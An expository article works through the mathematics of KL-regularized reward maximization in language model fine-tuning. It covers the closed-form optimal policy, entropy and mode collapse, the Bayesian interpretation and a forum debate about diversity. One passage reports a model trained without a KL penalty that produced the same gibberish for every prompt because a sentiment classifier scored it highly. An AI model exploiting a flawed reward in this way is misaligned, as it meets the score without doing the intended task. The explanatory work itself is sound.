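# Why KL-regularized reward maximization concentrates probability on a few high-reward outputs

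## Language models, rewards and the KL penalty

KL-regularized reward maximization is a way to fine-tune a language model. Developers start from a model that already writes fluent text, score its outputs with a number called a reward, and adjust the model to raise its average reward. A penalty called the KL term grows as the model's behaviour moves away from that of the starting model. OpenAI used this method to train InstructGPT, an early instruction-following version of its GPT-3 model. Such training often makes outputs less varied, because probability that the starting model spread over many outputs becomes concentrated on a few that score well. Basic probability theory is enough to work out how much of this loss of variety follows from the objective itself.

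### Outputs as a probability distribution

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats until it draws an end marker. The probability of the whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, including the end marker. Suppose the prompt is "Suggest a name for a grey cat." If the model gives "Ash" probability 0.4 as the first token and then the end marker probability 0.75, the complete answer "Ash" has probability 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3.

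For a fixed prompt x, a language model defines a probability distribution over complete outputs y, written π(y|x). The letter π stands for "policy", the reinforcement learning term for a rule that picks actions. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the whole sequence as the unit rather than individual tokens, which makes the arguments about concentration much easier to follow. Suppose the cat-naming model has only three possible outputs: "Smoky" with probability 0.5, "Ash" with 0.3 and "Pewter" with 0.2.

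Entropy measures how spread out such a distribution is:

H(π) = −Σ π(y) log π(y)

Entropy here uses the natural logarithm, so its unit is the nat. The exponential of the entropy is the effective number of outputs. Three equally likely outputs have entropy log 3 ≈ 1.10 and an effective number of 3. Probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 give an entropy of 0.39 and an effective number of about 1.5, although three outputs remain possible. The cat-naming model has an effective number of 2.8.

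Reported entropies measure different things. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a paper on training with random rewards, distinguishes the entropy of whole responses from the average entropy per token and the entropy of the final answers. For example, if a model always gives the same answer but words it in 100 equally likely ways, its effective number of responses is 100 and its effective number of answers is 1. The paper adds that none of these entropies alone shows whether the likely responses are correct.

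A mode here is a single output, or a group of similar outputs, to which the distribution gives high probability. If a model names a cat "Smoky" with probability 0.45, "Smokey" with 0.45 and "Pewter" with 0.10, the first two spellings form one mode with probability 0.9. The effective number of outputs is 2.6, but nine in ten samples would be the same name. Mode collapse is the loss of most modes, so that repeated samples are nearly the same.

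### From human comparisons to a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has three steps. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that produced InstructGPT. In the first step, supervised fine-tuning, paid labelers wrote examples of good answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to give those texts high probability, using about 13,000 prompts. The resulting model serves as the reference model, π_ref. In the second step, labelers ranked four to nine outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts, and the team fitted a reward model to the rankings. The reward model is a network that takes a prompt and an output and returns one number. In the third step, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the policy to maximize that number minus the KL penalty.

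Turning rankings into numbers requires an assumption about how preferences relate to rewards. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, under which the odds that a person prefers output A to output B are the exponential of the difference in their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Two outputs with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred to the other. If their rewards differ by 1, the higher-reward output has a 73% chance, and if they differ by 3, it has a 95% chance. The team splits each ranking into pairs and trains the reward model to minimize the average of −log P(winner preferred to loser). The loss on a pair is 0.13 if the reward model scores the winner 2 points above the loser, and 2.13 if it scores the winner 2 points below.

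The formula depends only on differences between rewards, so adding 5 to every reward leaves the fit unchanged. Ouyang and colleagues used this freedom to shift the rewards so that the labelers' demonstrations had an average reward of zero. The size of the difference between two rewards reflects how lopsided the preference was. Some tasks, such as mathematics problems, need no reward model because an automatic check can supply a verifiable reward, usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

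### Reward without a penalty

Suppose the reward model gives "Smoky" 1.0, "Ash" 1.2 and "Pewter" 0.9. The starting model's average reward is 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 1.2 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 1.04. Moving 0.01 of the probability from "Smoky" to "Ash" raises the average by 0.002, and moving it from "Pewter" to "Ash" raises it by 0.003. These gains are the same whether "Ash" currently has probability 0.3 or 0.98, because the average is linear in the probabilities. The average reward is therefore highest, at 1.2, when "Ash" has probability 1. Putting all the probability on "Ash" would still maximize the average if "Ash" scored only 1.001, because the size of its lead doesn't matter.

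Korbak and colleagues state the general result that the policy that maximizes expected reward puts all its probability on the highest-reward sequence, or only on the tied sequences if several share the highest reward. They stress that this differs from familiar problems in reinforcement learning because neither a perfect reward nor perfect exploration of the possible outputs would prevent it. They concede that one may want only the single best output for translation or summarization, but reply that a full distribution carries information about the model's uncertainty and that the single most likely output is often poor.

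In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a model to continue passages from books, using a reward from a classifier trained to recognise positive product reviews. Without a KL penalty, the model responded to all three prompts shown in the paper with the same string of nonsense, beginning "! These These These sound flowed instantly". The classifier rated such text 99.97% likely to be positive. Probability had concentrated on one output, as the algebra predicts, and that output was bad because the classifier had not been trained to score gibberish. Adding an entropy bonus made the samples somewhat more varied, but they were still gibberish and received the same score.

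### The penalized objective

The standard remedy is to maximize

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π‖π_ref)

In words: the average reward of outputs drawn from the policy, minus β times the divergence of the policy from the reference model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

which is the average, over the policy's own outputs, of the logarithm of how much more likely each output has become. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, of his course on post-training, describes how practitioners estimate it: they sample text from the policy, compute the log-probability of that text under both models, and subtract.

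If the reference model produces an output 1% of the time and the policy produces it 20% of the time, the log-ratio for that output is log 20 ≈ 3.0. With β = 0.1, the training procedure deducts 0.3 from the output's reward. The coefficient β is therefore the amount of reward deducted per nat of log-ratio. Ziegler and colleagues set it to 0.1 for summaries of news articles and 0.03 for summaries of Reddit posts. In other runs they let it vary to hold the divergence near a target of 6 or 10 nats. Dividing the objective by β does not change which policy is best, so only the ratio of reward to β matters, and doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.

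*Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016) took the KL penalty from control theory and applied it to networks that generate melodies and molecules. The penalty was meant to let a reward correct the networks' faults while preserving what they had learned from data and the diversity of their samples. Ziegler and colleagues later applied it to language models trained on human preferences. They intended it to act as an entropy bonus, keep outputs within the range where the reward model is valid, and keep the text coherent and on topic.

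In the melody experiments, Jaques and colleagues trained one network on rules of music theory alone. It drifted so far that the original network assigned its notes a typical probability of 0.026, about the same as for a random choice among the 38 available actions. Their penalized networks stayed closer to the data.

Current practice is mixed. Lambert reports that several 2026 recipes, including those for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, omit the KL penalty. Verifiable rewards are harder to exploit than learned ones, and developers of multi-step agents worry more about other kinds of drift.

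For the cat names, with β = 0.1, the penalty changes which policy wins:

| Probabilities of Smoky / Ash / Pewter | Average reward | KL from reference | Penalized objective | Effective number of outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 / 0.30 / 0.20 (reference) | 1.04 | 0 | 1.04 | 2.8 |
| 0.20 / 0.75 / 0.05 | 1.15 | 0.43 | 1.10 | 2.0 |
| 0 / 1 / 0 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.08 | 1.0 |

The intermediate policy now scores higher than total collapse. It is close to the optimal policy, which is the reference distribution reweighted by exp(reward/β). With β = 0.01, the order of the last two rows reverses, with values of 1.14 and 1.19.

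Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, give as one purpose of the penalty "deterring it from collapsing to a single mode", where "it" is the policy. An identity that *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) sets out makes the mechanism plain:

−KL(π‖π_ref) = H(π) + E[log π_ref(y)]

The KL penalty amounts to two bonuses, one for entropy and one for outputs to which the reference model assigns high probability. Jaques and colleagues also tried the second bonus alone, adding the original network's log-probability to the reward. The optimal policy was again deterministic, because the sum is just another reward with its own single best output. The entropy bonus alone fails differently, by letting the model produce gibberish. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) adds that a model can increase this bonus by writing longer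 responses.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* also proves that the best penalized policy gives every output some probability if the reference model does, and concludes that the policy "cannot collapse". This is true only in the narrow sense that no output's probability falls to zero. An output with a probability of one in a billion satisfies the theorem, but it would almost certainly not appear in a thousand samples.

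### Two directions of divergence

KL divergence is not symmetric. The usual penalty, KL(π‖π_ref), is the reverse KL, and KL(π_ref‖π) is the forward KL. Usage varies (*Probe with Participation Trophies* calls KL(π‖π_ref) "forward"), so it is safest to check the formula. If the reference model gives two outputs probability 0.5 each and the policy gives them 0.99 and 0.01, the reverse KL is 0.64 and the forward KL is 1.61. If the policy drops the second output, the reverse KL rises only to log 2 ≈ 0.69, but the forward KL becomes infinite, because it averages over the reference model's outputs and the policy now gives one of them probability zero.

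*Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (2026) shows that supervised fine-tuning minimizes the forward KL from the demonstrations to the model, which heavily penalizes the model for failing to cover a kind of answer that the demonstrations contain. The reinforcement learning step that follows has no such safeguard. An output that the policy drops adds nothing to the reverse KL, but the remaining outputs become more likely than before, which increases it. *TMPO* (2026), a paper on diffusion models, therefore overstates the case when it claims that under reverse KL a policy can collapse to one mode "without penalty". *CoDMD* (2026), a paper on video generation, shows that keeping only a mode that held a share w of the original probability incurs a penalty of exactly −log w. This is 0.11 nats for a mode with a 90% share and 4.6 nats for a mode with a 1% share, so the penalty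 is small when the policy collapses onto what the reference model already favoured.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximizing expected reward causes the collapse, and that the KL term opposes it with a strength that someone has to tune. Many accounts instead attribute the narrowing to the penalty, because they call reverse KL "mode-seeking". In *CoDMD*, reverse KL favors the largest mode only because the model is restricted to representing one. Lambert raises the same objection for language models, which can represent many modes at once. A policy free to take any shape brings the reverse KL to zero by copying the reference distribution, including all its modes.

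## The optimal policy: the reference model reweighted by exponentiated reward

The penalized objective has an exact solution. For a fixed prompt, the policy that maximizes it is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. This policy is the target distribution. To compute it, multiply each output's reference probability by the exponential of its reward divided by β, then rescale. For the cat names with β = 0.1, the calculation looks like this. The multipliers are relative to the one for "Smoky", since a factor common to all three names disappears in the rescaling.

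| Name | Reference probability | Reward | Multiplier | Product | Target probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoky | 0.50 | 1.0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Ash | 0.30 | 1.2 | 7.39 | 2.22 | 0.79 |
| Pewter | 0.20 | 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

A reward lead of 0.2 makes "Ash" more than four times as likely as "Smoky", although the reference model gave "Smoky" a higher probability. The effective number of outputs falls from 2.8 to 1.8.

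### Derivation with a Lagrange multiplier

The task is to choose the numbers π(y) that maximize

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π_ref(y))

subject to the constraint that they sum to 1. A Lagrange multiplier handles such a constraint by adding a term λ(1 − Σ π(y)) to the objective, after which one can treat each π(y) as free. Setting the derivative with respect to π(y) to zero gives

r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − β − λ = 0

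Solving for π(y) gives π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) · exp(−1 − λ/β). The last factor is the same for every output, and it must equal 1/Z for the probabilities to sum to 1. The second derivative of the objective with respect to π(y) is −β/π(y), which is negative, so this point is a maximum. The solution also has no negative probabilities, because exponentials are positive.

The derivative condition explains why the penalized optimum does not put all the probability on one output. At the optimum, the reward minus the penalty, r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), is the same for every output. In the example it is 1.10 for all three names. "Ash" has a reward of 1.2 and a penalty of 0.10. "Smoky" and "Pewter" have rewards of 1.0 and 0.9, and their penalties are negative (−0.10 and −0.20) because they are less likely than under the reference model. Moving probability to "Ash" always raises the expected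 reward, but it also raises the penalty on "Ash", so it stops improving the objective once the three values are equal.

### Derivation by rewriting the objective

A second route avoids calculus. Since r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), the objective is

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / (π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)) )

The denominator inside the logarithm is Z · π*(y). Taking Z out of the sum leaves

J(π) = −β · KL(π‖π*) + β log Z

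The last term doesn't depend on the policy. The divergence reaches its minimum of zero only at π = π*, so π* is the only maximizer and the objective's maximum is β log Z. Korbak and colleagues more loosely call the objective "proportional" to the negative divergence from the target.

The identity also shows that a policy's shortfall from the maximum score is proportional to its divergence from the target. In the cat example, the maximum is 1.103. The reference model has a divergence of 0.63 and scores 0.063 below the maximum, while the policy that always answers "Ash" has a divergence of 0.23 and scores 0.023 below it. This total collapse is not optimal, but it is closer to optimal than the unchanged reference model, and a training run that stops slightly short of the optimum could stop there.

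### What the derivations assume

Both derivations allow the policy to be any distribution. A real language model has a fixed number of parameters shared across all prompts, and Korbak and colleagues point out that it may be unable to represent the target. By the identity above, the best policy it can represent is the one that minimizes the reverse KL from the target, KL(π‖π*).

The derivations also assume exact optimization. Actual training uses only the outputs it samples, and the target may depend on outputs that it never samples. Suppose the reference model gives one excellent output a probability of one in a million, its reward divided by β is 20, and every other output has reward 0. The excellent output's multiplier is about 485 million, so its probability times its multiplier is about 485, compared with about 1 for all other outputs combined. The target therefore gives it a probability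 of about 99.8%, but a run that draws 10,000 outputs from the reference model has only about a 1% chance of sampling it.

An output with zero probability under the reference model keeps zero probability whatever its reward. When there are infinitely many possible outputs, the rewards also need an upper limit, or a similar condition, to keep Z finite. β must be positive too. Lambert shows a healthy run with β = 0, in which a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model trained on a verifiable reward. The reward climbed over about a million episodes, while the KL from the reference model rose and then fluctuated. The formula doesn't define a target policy for such a run. If several answers tie for the highest reward when β = 0, any division of probability among them maximizes the objective, and where the model ends up depends on the training process.

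### Z, constants and scale

Written out, the normalizer is

Z = Σ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

which is the average of exp(r/β) over outputs drawn from the reference model. Each prompt has its own Z. Nobody can compute it by direct summation for realistic outputs: with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁹⁴ sequences of length 20. Estimating Z from samples runs into the difficulty of the one-in-a-million output, since a few rare outputs may supply most of the total.

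Adding a constant c to every reward multiplies every exp(r/β) by exp(c/β). The same factor appears in Z and cancels, so the shift that Ouyang and colleagues applied to their rewards did not affect the target. The constant can differ between prompts because each prompt is normalized separately. A reward model can therefore score every answer to a prompt too high or too low by the same amount without changing the target.

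Multiplying every reward by c, by contrast, is the same as dividing β by c, since exp(c · r/β) = exp(r/(β/c)). If the cat-name rewards double, the multiplier that separates "Ash" from "Smoky" rises from e² ≈ 7.4 to e⁴ ≈ 55. The optimal policy approaches the reference model as β grows and total collapse as β shrinks toward zero, at a rate that depends on the gaps between rewards.

### Comparing two outputs

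Dividing the formula for one output by the formula for another removes Z:

log(π*(a)/π*(b)) = log(π_ref(a)/π_ref(b)) + (r(a) − r(b))/β

The log-odds between two outputs in the target are their log-odds in the reference model plus their reward difference divided by β. For "Ash" against "Smoky", the reference odds are 0.6, the reward difference is 0.2, and the target odds are 0.6 × e² ≈ 4.4. Other outputs don't affect these odds. If the model could also suggest "Cinder", all three existing names would lose some probability, but the odds between "Ash" and "Smoky" would stay at 4.4. Direct preference optimization uses this identity in reverse to infer rewards from a policy's probabilities.

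For a group of outputs, such as all the answers that take one side of a question, the multiplier is the average of exp(r/β) within the group, weighted by the reference model's probabilities. This average is higher when rewards within the group are uneven than when they are all equal, even if the mean reward is the same. Suppose β = 0.1 and two groups are equally likely under the reference model, each with an average reward of 1.0. In the first, every output scores 1.0. In the second, half the probability is on outputs that score 0.8 and half on outputs that score 1.2. The second group ends up 3.8 times as likely as the first, and almost all of its probability is on the outputs that score 1.2. A group can therefore become more likely than another because it contains a few outputs with very high rewards, even if its typical output is no better.

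### Reward as evidence

The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis after seeing evidence as its prior probability times the likelihood of the evidence, divided by a normalizer. Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayesian inference, with the reference model as the prior, exp(r/β) as the likelihood, Z as the overall probability of the evidence, and the target as the posterior.

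For example, let the reward be the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive, and let β = 1. Then exp(r) is that probability, and the target is the distribution of the reference model's texts given that they are inoffensive. Suppose the reference model gives one reply with probability 0.8 and another with probability 0.2. The first has a 25% chance of being inoffensive, and the second is certainly inoffensive. Multiplying each reply's probability by its chance of being inoffensive gives 0.2 for both, so each has a posterior probability of 0.5. The sum of these products, Z = 0.4, is the chance that a random reply from the reference model is inoffensive.

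Their derivation requires rewards of zero or below, since a likelihood can't exceed 1. Bounded rewards can always meet this requirement, because subtracting the highest reward from all of them leaves the target distribution unchanged. After that subtraction, exp(r/β) also works as an acceptance probability, so we can sample from the target without any training. We draw names from the reference model and accept "Ash" every time, "Smoky" 13.5% of the time and "Pewter" 5% of the time. The accepted names follow the target distribution exactly, and each one takes about 2.6 draws on average.

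Training enters as a way to avoid discarding so much. Variational inference approximates a posterior that is hard to compute by searching a family of manageable distributions for the member closest to it. For β = 1, Korbak and colleagues show that

log Z ≥ E[r(y)] − KL(π‖π_ref)

for every policy π. The right-hand side is the penalized objective, and statisticians call it the evidence lower bound. The gap between the two sides is KL(π‖π*), as the rewritten objective already showed. In the offensive-text example log Z is −0.92, the untrained model scores −1.11, and training closes the difference of 0.19.

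Knowing the form of the optimal policy helps developers separate choosing a target distribution from training a model to approximate it. They may choose a reward that defines a bad target, or they may choose a good target and fail to approximate it, and the two mistakes need different fixes. The target also doesn't have to come from exponentiating a reward. If a system must never curse, developers can set the probability of every text containing a curse to zero and rescale the rest, keeping their original proportions. Korbak's doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), extends this point by describing RLHF as a special case of matching a policy to a chosen distribution.

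*Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) uses the separation to apply the formula to models whose parameters cannot be changed. The method runs several copies of an agent in parallel, and at certain steps a small trained network predicts how much reward each copy will still earn. The method then drops unpromising copies and duplicates promising ones. If the predictions are accurate, the distribution of surviving runs approaches the target distribution as the number of copies grows. On three benchmarks (online shopping, science experiments and a crafting game), the method beat prompting. With enough computation, it also beat Group Relative Policy Optimization, a common reinforcement learning algorithm that needs access to the model's parameters.

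The formula is exact when the model writes the whole output itself, but it can fail for agents, because their environment determines part of each run. Suppose an agent flips a fair coin and earns 1 for heads and 0 for tails, with β = 0.5. The formula gives heads a probability of 88%, but no policy can change the odds of a fair coin. In *Aligning language models at Anthropic*, a page of his forum comments, Korbak describes this flaw in a closely related formula as an optimism bias, in which the agent acts as if the environment will always deliver the best next state, however unlikely.

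Korbak and colleagues concede that their account offers little help in choosing β. They also don't explain why average reward in RLHF experiments rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL from the reference model. The formula explains this at least in part. Let σ be the standard deviation of the reward under the reference model. When r/β varies only a little, the target's gain in average reward is about σ²/β and its KL is about σ²/(2β²), so the gain is about σ√(2·KL). For the cat names, this predicts a gain of 0.115, and the actual gain is 0.116. A full explanation would also have to show that a training run passes close to the targets for smaller and smaller values of β.

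### Does the penalty preserve diversity?

According to Korbak and colleagues, the Bayesian interpretation explains why KL-penalized training preserves the original model's fluency and diversity. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* concludes nearly the opposite, attributing the loss of diversity in aligned models to the KL regularizer. The two make different comparisons. Korbak and colleagues are comparing the penalized policy with one trained on reward alone, which is less varied, but the penalized policy may still be far less varied than the reference model.

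A Bayesian posterior can be narrow if the evidence is strong. Dividing the reward by β raises the likelihood to the power 1/β, so setting β = 0.1 has the same effect as ten independent raters all judging a text inoffensive. The first reply in the offensive-text example would pass all ten raters about once in a million tries, and its posterior probability would fall from 0.5 to roughly 0.000004. The prior preserves diversity only when differences in reward are modest compared with β.

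Korbak and colleagues also argue that RLHF succeeds because of the divergence, since reward maximization degenerates without it, while methods that match a distribution without maximizing reward work well. Those methods' success is evidence that reward maximization is unnecessary. But the success of the penalized objective itself can't be attributed to one rather than the other, because maximizing penalized reward and minimizing KL(π‖π*) rank all policies identically.

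### Should the best policy be random?

Researchers disagree about whether a nearly deterministic policy is a fault. Korbak and colleagues argue that a model shouldn't produce only the best output, even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. When they posted their argument on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research, it drew a reply from Paul Christiano, a co-author of the papers by Ziegler and colleagues and Stiennon and colleagues. He accepted the distinction between target and approximation, but thought that in practice a policy should often converge to zero entropy, because the best action is not random and a model should pick whatever looks best given its beliefs.

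He considered the counterexample of someone who samples a model several times and wants different attempts. Randomness helps there if the model has no memory of its earlier attempts. He preferred to reward the model for solving the problem given that its previous attempts failed. Suppose exactly one of two methods will work, the first with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.4, and the model gets two tries. A deterministic model without memory tries the first method twice and succeeds 60% of the time. The best random model without memory picks the first method with probability 0.6 on each try and succeeds 76% of the time. A deterministic model that remembers its first attempt tries both methods and always succeeds.

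Christiano saw no reason to think that staying close to web text was a good way to get ten varied samples, and said that anyone who wanted diversity should put it directly into the reward. He was interested in the KL penalty because it keeps the model exploring and slows its changes enough for the reward model to keep up. Another commenter distinguished collapse onto a bad output, which everyone wants to avoid, from collapse onto the best one, which may be fine.

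Jacob Hilton, a co-author of the InstructGPT paper, doubted that the choice mattered much yet. He expected any method that raises reward and limits the change to work while training changes a policy only slightly, even without an explicit penalty, if the training algorithm keeps each update small. Korbak found this plausible but replied that such limits act as implicit KL penalties and still amount to updating a prior.

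Korbak replied to Christiano that web text may already roughly match human preferences. If so, training has to adjust the distribution only a little, and the reward model has to be accurate only on text similar to web text. He added that a good Bayesian shouldn't trust a reward model blindly. Another participant defended the penalty on similar grounds, arguing that people may never be able to give reliable feedback on whether a model is telling the truth, and that staying close to existing data limits the damage from bad feedback.

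These are good reasons to keep a prior, but they depend on the reward being unreliable, so they don't support the stronger claim that collapse would be a fault even under a perfect reward. Korbak came close to granting this when a commenter asked about models that use search engines or hold conversations. He said that collapse onto the single best action in each situation is arguably what one wants from a decision-maker, and that the disagreement is mostly about whether a language model should be a decision-maker or a model of a distribution over texts. He thought closeness to human text might have value in itself for a conversational source of knowledge.

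Whether concentration is a problem therefore depends on what the outputs are for. A user who asks for the shortest route through a maze loses nothing if every sample is the same correct route. But a user who asks for a short story, or for the range of opinion on a policy, may lose variety that a reward for single outputs doesn't measure. Hwang and colleagues work on tasks of the first kind, and their practice fits Christiano's view. They approximate the whole target distribution, then note that someone who wants only the best run can keep the one with the highest total reward and discard the others.

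## How a larger reward scale narrows the distribution

A larger reward scale or a smaller β increases the reward term in the log-odds between two outputs and leaves the reference term unchanged. How quickly this narrows the distribution depends on how far apart the rewards are and which outputs the reference model favours.

The table shows the target distribution at three values of β for a prompt with five possible answers, A to E, when the reference model favours the worst ones.

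| Answer | Reward | Reference | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.288 | 0.001 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| B | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.291 | 0.019 | 8 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| C | 0.8 | 0.15 | 0.197 | 0.186 | 0.0001 |
| D | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.145 | 0.337 | 0.013 |
| E | 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.080 | 0.458 | 0.987 |
| Average reward | | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.999 |
| KL from reference | | 0 | 0.04 | 1.40 | 2.91 |
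| Effective number of answers | | 4.0 | 4.6 | 3.1 | 1.07 |

Going from the reference model to β = 0.1 raises the average reward by 0.43 and reduces the effective number of answers by about one. Lowering β further to 0.02, which is the same as multiplying every reward by five, raises the average reward by only 0.08 more and reduces the effective number of answers by another two.

### Why variety can rise before it falls

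At β = 1 the target is more varied than the reference model, which puts 70% of its probability on A and B, the answers with the lowest rewards. A mild reweighting moves probability from these common answers to the rare ones, which makes the distribution more even. A stronger reweighting continues this shift until probability concentrates on E.

Derivatives show when the rise ends. Let λ = 1/β, so that a larger λ means a larger reward scale, and write the target as

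π_λ(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(λ r(y)) / Z(λ)

Statisticians call such a set of distributions, one for each λ, an exponential family. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, collects its main properties and applies them to KL-regularized reward maximization. The derivative of log Z(λ) is the target's average reward, because differentiating each term of Z brings down a factor of r(y). It follows that

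d log π_λ(y) / dλ = r(y) − E[r]

where the average is over the current target. An answer gains probability as long as its reward is above the current average, and loses probability once the average has passed it. D grows from 0.10 to 0.34 as β falls to about 0.12. At that point the average reward reaches 0.9, and D shrinks from then on.

For any quantity f(y), the same formula gives dE[f]/dλ = Cov(f, r), the covariance of that quantity with the reward. Taking f to be the reward itself gives

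dE[r]/dλ = Var(r)

A smaller β therefore always raises the target's average reward, unless every output has the same reward. The KL divergence from the reference model is λE[r] − log Z(λ), and its derivative is

dKL/dλ = λ Var(r)

*Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (2026) proves this identity for any bounded reward. The entropy is −KL − E[log π_ref], so

dH/dλ = −λ Var(r) − Cov(r, log π_ref)

The variance term can only lower the entropy, and it vanishes at λ = 0. The covariance term can have either sign. It raises the entropy when outputs with higher rewards tend to be less likely under the reference model, as in the example, where the covariance starts at −0.156. The entropy rises until λ Var(r) matches the covariance in magnitude, at β ≈ 0.42 and 4.9 effective answers. It then falls, returning to the reference model's level at β ≈ 0.175.

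If the reference model already favours the higher-reward outputs, both terms lower the entropy. For example, if the rewards are reversed, running from 1.0 for A down to 0.2 for E, the effective number of outputs falls from 4.0 to 3.6 at β = 1. If all outputs are equally likely under the reference model, the covariance is zero and the entropy never rises.

The KL divergence, by contrast, keeps growing as β falls, even while the entropy rises. At β = 1, the KL is 0.04 but variety has increased, so you can't tell how much variety a model has lost during training from the KL alone.

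Dymetman also shows that, among all distributions with the same average reward, the target has the smallest reverse KL divergence from the reference model. In the example, any policy that reaches an average reward of 0.92 must therefore have a divergence of at least 1.40 nats, however well it is optimized.

### The limit as β goes to zero

As β shrinks, the target approaches the reference model restricted to the outputs with the highest reward. To prove this, let r_max be the highest reward, let M be the set of outputs that earn it, and let m be the total probability of M under the reference model, which must be above zero. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula for the target by exp(r_max/β) gives

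π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(−(r_max − r(y))/β) / (m + S)

where S is the sum of π_ref(y) · exp(−(r_max − r(y))/β) over the outputs outside M. Each exponent in S is negative and grows without bound as β goes to zero, so with finitely many outputs S goes to zero. An output outside M ends with probability zero. An output in M has an exponential factor of 1, so its probability approaches π_ref(y)/m. If several outputs tie for the highest reward, they keep their relative probabilities from the reference model, and the limit can still be varied.

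The KL divergence approaches −log m. In the example, M contains only E, so the limit is log 20 ≈ 3.00 nats, and the divergence is already 2.91 nats at β = 0.02.

The proof also gives a speed. If every output outside M trails by at least g, the probability outside M is at most

((1 − m)/m) · exp(−g/β)

The sufficient value of β is therefore proportional to the gap between the best and second-best rewards, and depends only logarithmically on the reference probability of the best outputs. For the five answers, with g = 0.1 and m = 0.05, any β ≤ 0.013 puts at least 99% of the probability on E. If E's reference probability were one in a million instead, β ≤ 0.0054 would be enough.

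*Beyond the Dirac Delta* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives the single-winner version of this limit for image generators. Its abstract describes collapse onto a Dirac delta, a distribution with all its probability at one point, as inherent in the objective. However, the paper's analysis assumes that a single output has the highest reward and that the reference model can produce it, and it reaches the Dirac delta only in the limit. At any fixed positive β, the target remains spread out to a degree that depends on β, the rewards and the reference model's probabilities.

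*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) also allows negative values of λ, for cases where the reward model may be severely misaligned with what people want. In the five-answer example, a large negative λ would concentrate the target on A.

For text, the limit restricts whole outputs rather than individual tokens. Suppose a reply can open with either of two equally likely words, and the reference model then earns the top reward 90% of the time after one and 10% of the time after the other. Restricting whole outputs to the top reward makes the first opening nine times as likely as the second, even though the top reward is possible after either. *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2025) constructs a different limit for problems with many steps, in which the policy is the reference model with suboptimal actions filtered out. Here, that policy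 would keep the two openings equally likely and still always earn the top reward. The paper proves that its limit preserves more diversity of actions than the ordinary one.

### Small gaps and large odds

When the reference model gives two outputs equal probability, their odds in the target distribution are exp(Δr/β), where Δr is the difference in their rewards. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 0.1 reward gap at β = 0.001, a value it describes as commonly used. The odds are then e¹⁰⁰, or more than 10⁴³ to 1. At β = 0.1, the same gap gives odds of about 2.7 to 1, and keeping the odds below 2 to 1 requires a β above about 0.144.

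A reward model can easily score two equally good answers 0.1 apart. At β = 0.001, the target distribution puts nearly all of their combined probability on the higher-scoring answer, even if the difference is only noise in the reward model.

GX-Chen and colleagues also trained policies on a toy problem in which each output is one of 100 tokens. With a small β, the trained policy collapsed onto the token with the highest reward. With a large β, it covered the high-reward tokens better, though still not perfectly, but also put more probability on poor ones. Raising β has both effects because the formula has no threshold for whether an output is good enough, so a reward gap of 0.1 counts as much between two terrible answers as between two excellent ones.

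*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* concludes in its ICLR 2026 abstract that the objective "by construction induces diversity collapse" in settings it calls common, such as a small β or equal rewards for all correct answers. The paper also shows target distributions with several modes at other values of β. The title is therefore too strong as a general statement, but it is accurate when reward gaps are large relative to β.

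The training algorithm can change the size of the reward gaps relative to β. Group Relative Policy Optimization, which Liu and colleagues build on, samples a group of outputs for each prompt. It subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.05, a gap of 0.1 becomes 2, so a prompt whose samples all score about the same gets a much larger effective reward scale than β suggests.

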